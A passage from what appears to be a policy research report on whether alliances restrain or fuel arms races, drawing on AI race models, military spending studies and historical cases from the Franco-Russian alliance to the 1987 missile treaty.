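### A rival with little to lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time and reaches a different conclusion. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it can use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it has had longer to make safe. A state that is level with its competitor can still compete with the safer version. One that is somewhat behind may see a gamble as its only chance, while one that is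 very far behind gives up. The paper finds that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology still has a good chance of working.

Higher enmity never reduces the risk in their model. They think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with the United States on a new weapon, but Russia might. They offer no evidence for this comparison, though it matches the low enmity assigned to an ally in the arithmetic above.

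In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simple game chose the unsafe option more often than people who were ahead. This gives some support to the idea of the desperate laggard, but the result may not apply to governments, which have advisers, laws and voters to restrain them.

An alliance that lengthens the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 might therefore make the rival give up or make it reckless. Stafford and colleagues consider the same choice for middle powers, which might make the world safer by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further away. They warn against treating this as general advice, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than either option.

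### Making safety cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. This probably overstates the conflict between the two, since a military gains little from a system that fails in use, and some of the testing that prevents accidents also makes a system work better. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume a similar fixed trade-off and acknowledge that this is restrictive.

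Allies could reduce the competitive penalty for safety by sharing test results. In the first example above, suppose that sharing halves this penalty for the leader and its ally, but not for the rival. The leader's score is now 1.0 − 0.5s. The rival can score at most 0.6, by taking no precautions at all, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.8 and still win. At that level, the ally would not lower its own safety to beat the leader. Sharing test results therefore doubles the leader's safety from 0.4, a much bigger improvement than pooling achieved, without requiring the allies to merge their programmes or extend their lead in capability.

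The benefit shrinks if safer technology makes states take more risks. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity between the states, the one that was behind avoided using the most powerful version of its technology while each use had more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Once that chance fell just below 17 per cent, both states deployed their most powerful versions throughout the race, and the total risk jumped. Small improvements in safety could therefore increase the total risk, though large ones still reduced it.

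Sharing technology might make allies' AI systems more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. But competition can also delay deployment, because a firm may wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Allies might also wait if they trust each other to report failures.

### If nobody wins outright

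In the models discussed so far, a single prize usually goes to whoever succeeds first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the advantage of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If several countries end up with similar systems, each has less reason to sacrifice safety for a few months' lead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while knowledge about safety improves at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they cannot sustain an arrangement to develop only as fast as safety knowledge improves. If it is moderate, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects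 the other to do. If it is high, racing at full speed regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

For a constant risk, the middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α measures how much a firm's own progress adds to its profits, and β measures how much its competitor's progress takes away. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the range runs from 0.5 to 1, so a risk of 0.7 would allow both firms to hold back. Allies presumably harm each other less, which would mean a lower β. If β is 0.2, the range starts at 0.9, and both firms would race at a risk of 0.7.

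In this calculation, friendlier competitors are worse at restraining themselves, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. Two firms that hardly hurt each other both profit from advancing together, so neither has much reason to stop. This result depends on the firms caring only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also considered the harm to society, as allied governments should. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their most advanced systems for a long time, so allies that let each other inspect unreleased models would have a better chance of restraining themselves.

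*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models a race between two states, but one in which disaster can be worse than losing to the rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. When leaders fear disaster enough, both states prefer to pause, even if they are not friendly. At lower levels of fear, the state in front may pause while the one behind keeps racing. This suggests that allies who convince only the leading state of the danger may not stop the race. The model's conclusion depends on how bad governments think losing control of AI would be. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

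### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer a laggard something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research towards an AI breakthrough that would transform the balance of power. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, they agree only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of winning, and if the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it has little to fear.

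Stafford and Trager write about rivals, but a patron could offer the same bargain to an ally that is considering building its own frontier model. Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent. When the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, even their own allies wanted something in exchange for signing, and the final text promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

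Cash is less reliable in the model because the laggard falls further behind each year. Eventually it can no longer threaten to resume the race, and the leader can stop paying. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works. This seems to have the same weakness as cash, because an ally that only rents an AI model learns little about building one and loses bargaining power the longer it relies on the deal.

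### When the closest competitor is at home

Stafford and Trager count private research as a state's own if the state has better access to it than other countries do, for example because of export controls. But a company's closest competitor may be another company in the same country.

Suppose the leader at 1.0 is an American company, and a second American company has a capability of 0.95 and an enmity of 0.5, because it would lose customers and investors if the leader won. By the same arithmetic, the second company would undercut any safety level above 0.1, so the leader chooses 0.1. Neither reassuring the ally nor slowing down the foreign rival would change the leader's choice. The American government could raise the safety level by setting a minimum standard for both companies.

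## Do states with allies arm less?

Military spending records are one way to check whether states with allies arm less. Findings differ, partly because many studies treat all alliances alike and partly because an alliance's effect is hard to separate from that of the threat behind it.

### Democratic and non-democratic allies

Digiuseppe and Poast used data on 5,889 country-years (one country in one year) between 1950 and 2001. They counted only defence pacts, in which a state promises to help an ally under attack, and left out promises to consult or to stay neutral. States with a pact spent more on average than states without one, but only because pacts with non-democracies pulled the average up:

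| Defence pacts | Average military spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Any | 4.9 |
| Only with democracies | 3.1 |
| Only with non-democracies | 9.1 |

These averages mix rich countries with poor ones and countries at war with countries at peace. Digiuseppe and Poast therefore adjusted for national income, political system, wars, rivals' military spending and the state's own spending the year before. When they treated all defence pacts alike, the estimated effect was an increase in spending of about half a per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they separated allies by political system, a pact with a democracy was associated with about 5 per cent lower spending and a pact with a non-democracy with about 3 per cent higher spending.

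The 5 per cent is the difference in a single year, and military budgets change slowly. In the model, about 90 per cent of one year's reduction carries over into the next, and the pact then adds a further cut. After t years, the total reduction in the logarithm of spending is 0.0525 × (1 − 0.903^t) / (1 − 0.903), which is equivalent to a cut of 5 per cent after one year, 19 per cent after five and 38 per cent after twenty. Digiuseppe and Poast's own simulation puts spending after twenty years at 39 per cent below that of a state with no allies. This is a projection that assumes the pact keeps reducing spending at the same rate for two decades and nothing else changes.

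The higher spending of states with non-democratic allies seems to be due in large part to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, whose members had little say in their own budgets. When Digiuseppe and Poast accounted separately for membership of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the increase fell to about 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

The saving from democratic allies remained in this test, so NATO does not explain it. But the same estimates suggest that NATO members may not spend less overall. NATO membership was itself associated with about 7 per cent higher spending, which more than cancels the 5 per cent saving. Spending also rose by about 2 per cent with each step on a scale of peacetime military coordination from 0 to 3, and NATO scores at least 2 because it has a formal military organisation. Together, these figures imply that a NATO member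 would spend about 5 per cent more than a similar state with no pact. Digiuseppe and Poast do not make this calculation, and its margin of error is unknown, but it is a reason not to apply their main result to America's largest alliance.

### How firm is the promise?

In *Alliance Participation, Treaty Depth and Military Spending* (2021), Alley compared alliances from 1919 to 2007 by the depth of their treaties rather than by who their members were. Depth means how much formal defence cooperation a treaty commits its members to. Junior allies in deep alliances tended to reduce their military spending, while joining a shallow alliance often raised it. Alley argues that this is because deep treaties are more credible.

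This seems to conflict with Digiuseppe and Poast's finding that closer coordination goes with higher spending. Both results could be right, because Alley studied only junior allies, while Digiuseppe and Poast included patrons, who may have to spend more to maintain a deep alliance. The studies also measure cooperation differently and cover different periods.

A government may judge its patron more by recent behaviour than by an old treaty. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, examined American alliances between 1960 and 2010 alongside a combined score for six other signs of support: visits by leaders, public statements, joint exercises, arms transfers, troop deployments and nuclear weapons deployments. An American defence pact without much other support made no detectable difference to a state's military spending. When the support score was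 at the 90th percentile, a pact was associated with military spending about 0.9 percentage points of GDP lower. That is a large effect compared with that of involvement in an international military dispute, which raised spending by only about 0.1 points. Excluding NATO members hardly changed the result.

DiGiuseppe and Shea also found that pacts backed by strong support were associated with lower military spending by the ally's rivals. If that pattern holds, reassuring allies could slow both sides of an arms race. They conclude that the United States should be wary of withholding support to make its allies spend more, because the allies' enemies may spend more too.

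The comparison behind these findings is between allies and non-allies that receive equally strong American support. It is not between well-supported and poorly supported allies. The difference becomes clear when their published estimates are used to work out spending in each case, relative to a state with no pact and a support score of zero:

| Difference in military spending (points of GDP) | No American pact | American pact |
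|---|---|---|
| State's own spending, support score of zero | 0 | −0.3 |
| State's own spending, strong support | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Its rival's spending, support score of zero | 0 | −0.5 |
| Its rival's spending, strong support | +2.3 | +0.7 |

Among American allies, those with strong support spend slightly more than those with a support score of zero, and their rivals spend over a percentage point more. The pact looks effective mainly because non-allies with strong American support, and their rivals, spend so much. Israel, for example, receives extensive American help without a defence treaty. Washington probably sends the most support to the most dangerous places, as DiGiuseppe and Shea recognise, so these figures do not show that reassurance causes arming. They also do not show that more reassurance would make an ally or its rival spend less.

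### Do small allies free-ride?

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that the smaller members of an alliance would do less than their share, and found that NATO's larger economies devoted more of their income to defence in 1964. Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, think this kind of evidence proves little. The United States, unlike Denmark, had troops around the world and would have spent a larger share of its income even if NATO had never existed. The correlation between a member's size and its defence burden also fell, from 0.49 in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures to about 0.10 by 1975.

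Plümper and Neumayer looked at changes in spending instead, because a country's global commitments affect how much it spends more than how fast its spending grows. For twelve NATO allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how strongly each responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when it outpaced America's. They added the two responses to give each ally a score. An ally that fully matched either country's growth would score 1, and they called any ally with a lower score a free-rider.

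Only Portugal, a dictatorship for most of the period, passed the threshold, with a score of 1.12. West Germany scored 0.63, but its result was uncertain because it passed in one alternative version of the model. Norway scored 0.51. Britain scored −0.36, meaning that its spending growth tended to fall when the superpowers' spending growth rose.

Free-riding among these countries varied with location but not with size. Leaving Portugal aside, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea free-rode less, and free-riding increased with distance from Moscow. Turkey was an exception, with a score of −0.19 despite its border with the Soviet Union. The pattern resembles the contrast between exposed West Germany and sheltered Japan. Lanoszka notes that NATO's members in Central and Eastern Europe began to arm against Russia during the Ukrainian crisis.

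A score below 1 does not mean that the alliance reduced an ally's spending. Britain was giving up its empire in these years and might have spent less even without NATO. The test compares allies with full matching, which a state without allies might not achieve either.

Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, extended the analysis beyond NATO to 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. He found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's total GDP free-ride. The two studies disagree about how common free-riding is, but neither supports the prediction that the smallest allies free-ride the most.

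Allies can also free-ride on the United States and still outspend the enemy. Kosiak (2026), in a policy note for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, points out that NATO's members other than the United States together spend more than twice as much on their armed forces as Russia does. By most comparisons during the Cold War, all of NATO, including the United States, had only a modest lead over the Warsaw Pact.

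### Spending less by cooperating better

Lower spending could also mean that allies get more for their money. Kinne and Kang (2023), in *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*, studied agreements between pairs of countries on matters such as joint exercises, military research, arms trade and intelligence sharing. Unlike alliances, these agreements don't commit either side to fight for the other. They have spread quickly since the early 1990s, and much of what allies now do together on AI looks more like these agreements than a promise to go to war.

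Between 1990 and 2010, each additional agreement raised by about 9 per cent the odds that a country would move up a step on an eleven-step scale of military spending. Kinne and Kang think this is because each partner can stop cooperating if the other contributes too little. But the odds fell by about 2 per cent for each pair of the country's partners that also had an agreement with each other.

Triangles multiply quickly in a well-connected group. A country with 25 agreements and no triangles had about eight times the odds of increasing its spending as a country with no agreements. That difference disappeared if just 15 per cent of the possible triangles existed.

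If countries in these networks were free-riding, they would have cut back most when their partners spent heavily. Kinne and Kang found no sign of this and concluded that the savings came from efficiency. Partners that share standards and training methods can cooperate more cheaply. The evidence is indirect, since they measured what countries spent and not how much security they got for it. But it means that a country can spend less without slowing its military build-up.

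### What allies cost the patron

An alliance can reduce its junior members' spending and still increase the total if the patron has to spend more to protect them. Alley and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann estimated from American defence budgets between 1947 and 2019 that each new alliance commitment added between $11 billion and $21 billion a year.

By rough arithmetic, the 39 per cent saving projected for a state with a democratic ally would outweigh this only if the new ally would otherwise have spent at least $28 billion a year, or $54 billion at the higher estimate. Most countries spend far less, so on these figures adding a small ally would increase total spending even if the ally cut its own budget by more than a third.

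The estimate of the cost may be too high. The United States signed many of its treaties early in the Cold War, when fear of the Soviet Union was also pushing up its budget, and some of that increase may be wrongly attributed to the treaties in a statistical model. In testimony to the US Senate, Mastro (2025) cited a 2016 RAND estimate that cutting American security commitments by 80 per cent would save $126 billion a year. At $11 billion each, twelve commitments would cost more than that. RAND also expected such a cut to reduce American trade by $577 billion a year, so a smaller defence budget would not necessarily leave the country better off.

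### Which came first?

All of these studies face a selection problem. Threatened states tend to arm and look for allies at the same time, so states that form alliances already differ from those that do not. Causation can also run backwards, when a government looks for a protector because its military spending is low. Campbell (2019) makes a similar criticism of research on whether alliances prevent wars, because the risk of war also affects which states form alliances.

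There is evidence of reverse causation, in which military spending affects alliances, but the direction of the effect differs between studies. Digiuseppe and Poast found that states that spent less on their militaries were more likely to have a pact with a democracy. Huang, in a University of Chicago thesis covering 1960 to 2000, found that states with heavy military burdens were more likely to add backup defence ties to their existing ones.

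Comparing each country with itself over time removes the influence of anything permanent, such as an exposed border. When Digiuseppe and Poast made this comparison, the saving from a democratic ally stayed at about 5 per cent. They also found no sign that states built up their forces just before joining an alliance, which would have made a later cut look like an effect of the treaty. But the comparison can't rule out the effect of a threat that changed in the same year as the alliance. Their adjustment for rivals' military spending helps only if those budgets reflect what governments feared.

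Digiuseppe and Poast then estimated three equations together, one for spending and one for each kind of alliance, to allow for spending and alliances affecting each other. Separating the two effects requires something that influences whether a state has an ally but does not directly influence its budget. They used whether the state had the same kind of ally the year before. They still found the saving, but it is doubtful that last year's alliance meets this requirement. If an alliance changes budgets slowly, as their own twenty-year projection implies, it could well affect the next year's spending directly.

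DiGiuseppe and Shea argue that selection works against their conclusion, because threatened states receive more American support and also spend more on their militaries, which should hide any saving. This is plausible for the effect of support, but their result depends on comparing allies with non-allies. If Washington offers treaties only to states unlikely to draw it into conflict, as Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue, the non-allies it supports probably face more danger than its allies do. Selection would then exaggerate the effect of a treaty on spending.

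Kinne and Kang's model includes the choice of partners. It simulates countries forming agreements and setting their budgets at the same time, then adjusts the strength of each influence until the simulations match the real data. This deals with selection better than treating partnerships as given, if governments choose partners roughly as the model assumes.

A sudden change in an alliance for reasons unrelated to the threat would be better evidence. In June 2018, President Trump unexpectedly ended joint military exercises with South Korea, hoping to get North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, South Korea announced plans for an aircraft carrier and a 10 per cent increase in military spending, citing an uncertain security environment. DiGiuseppe and Shea offer this as an example of an ally responding to doubts about its patron. It is only one case, and South Korea may have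 wanted the carrier for other reasons.

### From arming to arms races

Higher spending does not by itself show that states are racing each other. Most of these studies only adjust for rivals' spending, but that adjustment also gives some indication of how strongly states race. In Digiuseppe and Poast's main estimates, doubling the military spending of a state's rivals went with an increase in the state's own spending of less than half a per cent in the same year and about 5 per cent in the long run. The average state in their data was therefore not racing very hard. But an average over more than 150 countries can easily hide a few intense races, and the competition between the United States and China resembles those more than the average.

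Plümper and Neumayer estimate that when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending, West Germany raised its own spending growth by about 0.7 points for every point of Soviet growth. France and Italy showed no clear response. Because these allies reacted so differently to the same rival at the same time, a single figure for the alliance's response would be misleading.

### What military budgets can say about AI

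Digiuseppe and Poast include developing technology among the ways a state can arm itself, but they measure only total military spending, most of which goes on things other than research. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and their spending does not appear in a defence budget. A state could therefore cut its military spending by 39 per cent while a company on its territory trained ever larger models, and these studies would count it as arming less.

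Budgets also don't measure safety margins, because money for longer testing and for faster fielding adds to the same total. Kinne and Kang's finding about efficiency suggests that allies that share data, computing power and test results might spend less and still advance faster.

The timescale is another reason for caution, because the largest savings in these studies build up over decades, whereas companies replace their leading AI models within months. An ally that trusts its patron might eventually let its own AI industry shrink, but a sudden loss of trust would probably have a much faster effect.

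The findings about trust are the most likely to carry over to AI, because they concern how governments judge promises rather than what they buy. Alley's results on deep treaties suggest that junior allies will probably rely on American AI more readily if access comes with detailed commitments than if it rests on a general statement of friendship. The findings about geography may carry over less well. An army threatens nearby countries most, but an AI system that can break into computer networks may threaten a distant country just as much, so Portugal might have as much reason to build defences as Poland.

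To find out whether alliances restrain or accelerate AI development, researchers would need to track public funding for national models, government purchases of computing power, and the time between finishing a model's training and releasing it. They would then need to compare these measures before and after an alliance changed, and separate government decisions from companies' commercial plans.

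## Did past alliances feed arms races with their rivals or help to end them?

Military budgets record what governments spent but not who asked them to spend it. For some past arms races, historians can read those requests in the minutes of staff talks and the terms of loans between allies.

### French money and Russian railways

France and Russia became allies between 1891 and 1894, for different reasons. *The Franco-Russian Alliance and Russian Railways, 1891–1914* (Collins, 1973) finds that France mainly feared Germany, while Russia mainly needed capital for its industry and could no longer rely on Berlin for loans. *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (Luntinen, 1984) reconstructs the military talks from French archives. The Russian generals wanted to destroy Austria-Hungary first, while the French generals wanted both armies to concentrate on Germany. Under the military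 convention that followed, France would send 1.3 million men against Germany and Russia would send 700,000 to 800,000. The convention, which W. W. Norton reprints in translation, also obliged the two general staffs to consult constantly and share what they knew about enemy armies.

The Franco-Russian alliance did not set off an arms race by itself. According to Stevenson's *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (2016), the continental powers had been expanding their armies since 1887. A large German army law of 1893 helped persuade the Russians to accept the convention, so in that case arming led to the alliance. A calmer period followed, with the alliance in force throughout. French military spending grew more slowly in the 1890s, Russia directed much of its growing budget towards Asia, and the German army stayed almost the same size while the Kaiser built a navy.

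The calm ended after 1909. These were the main steps on land, with the triggers that Stevenson identifies:

| Year | Measure | Immediate trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Russia reorganises its army so that it can mobilise faster | Russia's retreat over the Austrian annexation of Bosnia in 1908–09 |
| 1912 | Germany expands its army and puts it ahead of the navy | The Moroccan crisis of 1911 |
| 1913 | Germany expands its army again | The First Balkan War |
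| 1913 | France lengthens military service from two years to three | The German law of 1913 |
| 1914 | Russia approves its "Great Programme" to enlarge the army | The First Balkan War, though less directly |

None of these triggers was a request from an ally. Stevenson considers the Russian reorganisation of 1910 the best candidate for the start of the race. It cannot have pleased the French, because it moved troops east, away from the German border. Luntinen thinks the Russians were trying at the time to hide that they intended to ignore the alliance. Herrmann, in *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War*, dates the race from 1912, when Russia appeared to be regaining its capacity to fight. The alliance can be blamed more if the later date is right, because it had almost no force in 1910 but France was pressing Russia hard by 1912.

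French policy changed because Russia gave France only lukewarm support against Germany in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. According to Christensen and Snyder, whose theory of chain-ganging draws on this period, French leaders decided that abandonment by Russia was a worse danger than entrapment in a Balkan war. Some officials even thought it would be best if a war began in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight.

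In July 1912 the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, asked his Russian counterpart, Yakov Zhilinsky, to attack Germany at the same time as France did. Zhilinsky said that Russia would send at least 800,000 men and that the Germans would feel the attack after the fifteenth day of mobilisation. He made this a definite promise in August 1913. The two armies had only just become able to coordinate in wartime, as they had no reliable wireless links until 1912–13. In earlier experiments with carrier pigeons, only 8 of 65 birds had reached their destination.

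Russia's railways were the main obstacle. An army corps needed about 130 trains to reach the frontier, and a double-track line could carry about 32 military trains a day, so each corps occupied a line for roughly four days. Only eight lines led west from the interior, and some of those had only a single track. The French general staff drew up a list of improvements and calculated that doubling two of the lines would save four days.

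France could press the point because Russia wanted to borrow in Paris. Russia could borrow 500 million francs a year on condition that it built the strategic lines within four years. By then the generals' list had grown to 5,330 kilometres of track. This surprised Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister and finance minister, who tried to replace some of the military lines with ones more useful to the economy. According to Stevenson, the agreement reached in December 1913 would have allowed Russia to move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18.

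France also required longer military service of its own citizens. Its government introduced the Three-Year Law in March 1913, and the Senate approved it in August after a bitter parliamentary debate, as Fondation Jean-Jaurès recounts in *La France de 1914 était-elle antimilitariste ?* The government said the law would protect the border against a surprise attack. Stevenson writes that it was also meant to prepare the army for the immediate offensive into Germany that France had promised Russia.

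The Great Programme was larger still. By Luntinen's figures, it would have raised Russia's annual intake of conscripts from 450,000 to 585,000 and its peacetime army from about 1.3 million to 1.7 million men by 1917.

### The German reply

Germany considered building more railways and fortresses in the east. Its leaders knew much about what was coming. Stevenson's figure of 30 per cent rests on letters that Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, wrote to the chancellor in December 1913 and July 1914. The staff talks were not very secret either. In August 1913 a small New Zealand newspaper, the *Wairarapa Age*, reported in *France and Russia* that a French military mission had arrived in St Petersburg to discuss adapting the railways for strategic use.

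To German planners, 1914 looked like a better time for war than any later year. The French had carried out the Three-Year Law by calling up two new groups of conscripts at once, so two-thirds of their soldiers were raw recruits. By 1917 those recruits would be trained, and Russia would have faster railways and a bigger army. Germany would also struggle to pay for another round of expansion. Stevenson argues that this outlook encouraged German leaders to risk war in July 1914, but he does not think it forced them to. That spring they were still considering peaceful responses, such as building more fortresses.

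Russia's 1913 railway plan failed because of outside circumstances, according to *Railways (Russian Empire)* (Cvetkovski, 2014). The agreement to fund the network therefore alarmed Germany without giving Russia the railways.

### What the alliance added

France and Russia would probably have armed against Germany even if they had never been allies. Russia had been humiliated over Bosnia, and good harvests after 1909 gave it the money to rearm. Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*, a popular history, notes that the government expected to pay for the Great Programme, apart from the railways, without loans. Other explanations of the race also give alliances only a modest role. The historian Adam Tooze, as summarised in The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI*, emphasises uneven economic growth, which threatened to shift the military balance. An article in Military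 Strategy Magazine blames the great powers' habit of using armed threats to deter and coerce one another.

The alliance's effect is clearest in the railways, because Kokovtsov's resistance gives some idea of what Russia would have built without French pressure. Even there, French pressure was not the only cause, since the Russians themselves proposed an additional line to Warsaw.

Historians disagree about whether France or Russia led their alliance. Tomaszewski (1992), in *Triple Entente or Unholy Alliance?*, describes an alliance that France had come to dominate by 1914, to Russia's detriment. Luntinen argues, in effect, that the Russian generals accepted a simultaneous attack because it made military sense to them too. Snyder thinks France was the more dependent ally, which would explain why it tightened the alliance by increasing its own commitment. The war plans fit Luntinen's view better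 than Tomaszewski's. Russia agreed to the French timetable, but it kept troops back to guard against Sweden and Turkey despite Joffre's objections, and it planned to use 39 infantry divisions against Austria-Hungary and 43 against Germany.

French money could also hold Russia back. In *The Land Arms Race and World War I*, a review of books by Stevenson and Herrmann, McTague (1998) writes that Russia wanted to assert itself in the Balkans after 1908 but backed down when France threatened to withdraw a large loan. The threat may not have mattered much, since Stevenson, in a later chapter, attributes Russia's retreat over Bosnia largely to the poor state of its army. But France evidently had the financial leverage to restrain its ally, and after 1911 it used that leverage to press Russia to move faster.

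Tomaszewski thinks that alliances helped to cause the First World War by becoming too rigid. 1914-1918-online's *Alliance System 1914* argues the opposite, that leaders took greater risks because they were unsure whether their allies would stand by them. After the Moroccan crisis, France became less cautious because it doubted that Russia would stand by it, which supports the second view.

In the rival bloc, by contrast, mistrust led Austria-Hungary and Italy to arm against each other despite their alliance. Between 1904 and 1911 they built fortifications in the Alps and battleships for the Adriatic, which left less money for the arms race against France and Russia.

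### The alliance that ended at Washington

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in battleships. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and Japan planned a fleet with eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, first against Russia and then against Germany. By 1921 neither Russia nor Germany had a fleet that threatened them in the Pacific, and many Americans suspected that the alliance was now aimed at the United States. A clause added in 1911 was supposed to excuse Britain from fighting the Americans, but it did not remove the suspicion.

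The British Empire was divided over whether to renew the alliance with Japan. Australia and New Zealand, which lay within reach of the Japanese navy, wanted to keep Japan as a friend. Canada wanted to let the alliance lapse to keep good relations with the United States.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, including many still under construction, and stop building new ones for ten years. The treaty signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The limit for France and Italy was 175,000 tons each. In the separate Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult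 if a dispute arose. This treaty also ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance.

The ratio suggests why the Americans wanted the alliance gone. If Britain and Japan might fight together, a cautious American planner would compare 5 units of American battleships with their combined 8, rather than with Japan's 3. The United States could accept equality with Britain much more easily once Britain had no obligation to Japan.

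Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60 per cent, so Hughes refused to go higher. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines, and Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong. Without better bases, neither navy could easily fight near Japan.

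The end of the alliance made this agreement easier to reach, but financial pressure was probably a more important cause. Japan's navy was consuming about a third of the government's budget, Britain had enormous war debts, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships it had authorised. All three governments would have had reasons to stop building even if the alliance had survived.

Critics of Britain's decision to give up the alliance say that it lost its best means of influencing Japan and offended Japanese leaders who had valued the connection. But the alliance had not done much to restrain Japan. In 1915, while it was in force, Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan extensive control over Chinese affairs. Britain and the United States objected and persuaded Japan to drop the most extreme demands, but it obtained most of the rest.

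The Washington treaty stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies soon competed to build those instead. A 1930 treaty limited cruisers for the three largest navies. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington system, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

In April 1935, Britain joined France and Italy in condemning German rearmament. In June, it agreed with Germany alone that the German fleet could grow to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's and could include submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. British officials reasoned that Germany would build anyway and that a ceiling was better than nothing. France was a partner and not a full ally, although Britain had guaranteed its border with Germany, and the French resented a deal that set aside part of the peace treaty without their consent.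 The agreement damaged trust among the three partners and restrained Germany very little, since German shipyards had still not reached the 35 per cent limit when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

### Missiles for Western Europe

During the Cold War, pressure for new weapons sometimes came from the junior allies. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit any country in Western Europe but not most of the United States. In a speech in London in October 1977, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that limiting only the superpowers' long-range weapons would leave the Soviet advantage in Europe untouched. West Europeans also doubted that an American president would answer an attack on them with missiles fired from the United States, because the Soviet Union could then strike American cities.

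American officials initially thought that their submarines could already hit the necessary targets. They later agreed to send new missiles to Europe, partly to repair relations with their allies. President Carter had encouraged Schmidt to support the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill with radiation more than blast, and had then postponed its production in 1978, leaving Schmidt open to criticism at home. Allied pressure helps to explain why the Americans sent so many missiles to Europe, but not why they developed them, since that work was already under way.

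In December 1979 NATO adopted the dual-track decision. It would deploy 572 American missiles from 1983, with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, while the United States offered to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. The allies influenced both parts of the plan. West Germany insisted that at least one other continental country without its own nuclear weapons accept the missiles, and several governments could not have defended the deployment at home without the offer of talks.

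Many Europeans still opposed it. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn, and about half a million did so in The Hague. Schmidt had feared that the Americans would stay out of a nuclear war in Europe, but many of the protesters feared that the Americans would start one there. In Snyder's terms, the missiles eased Schmidt's fear of abandonment but increased the protesters' fear of entrapment.

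The Soviet Union at first responded by arming further. The West German parliament approved the missiles on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow then announced that it would place more missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Judged only by events up to 1984, the dual-track decision would look like a clear case of an alliance speeding up an arms race.

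In December 1987, US President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### Did the deployment force the bargain?

Supporters of the deployment point out that in 1981, before NATO had any of its new missiles in place, Reagan proposed abolishing the main missiles in dispute. Soviet leaders rejected the idea but accepted a broader version of it after NATO deployed its missiles. They had particular reason to fear the Pershing II, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

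The timing makes this explanation less convincing. The first NATO missiles arrived four years before the treaty, and for more than a year the Soviet government responded with missiles of its own. Its position changed substantially only under Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on the military. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any agreement on these missiles must also limit American missile defences. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by half a million men, with no matching promise from NATO. He might therefore have withdrawn many of the SS-20s even if NATO had never deployed its missiles.

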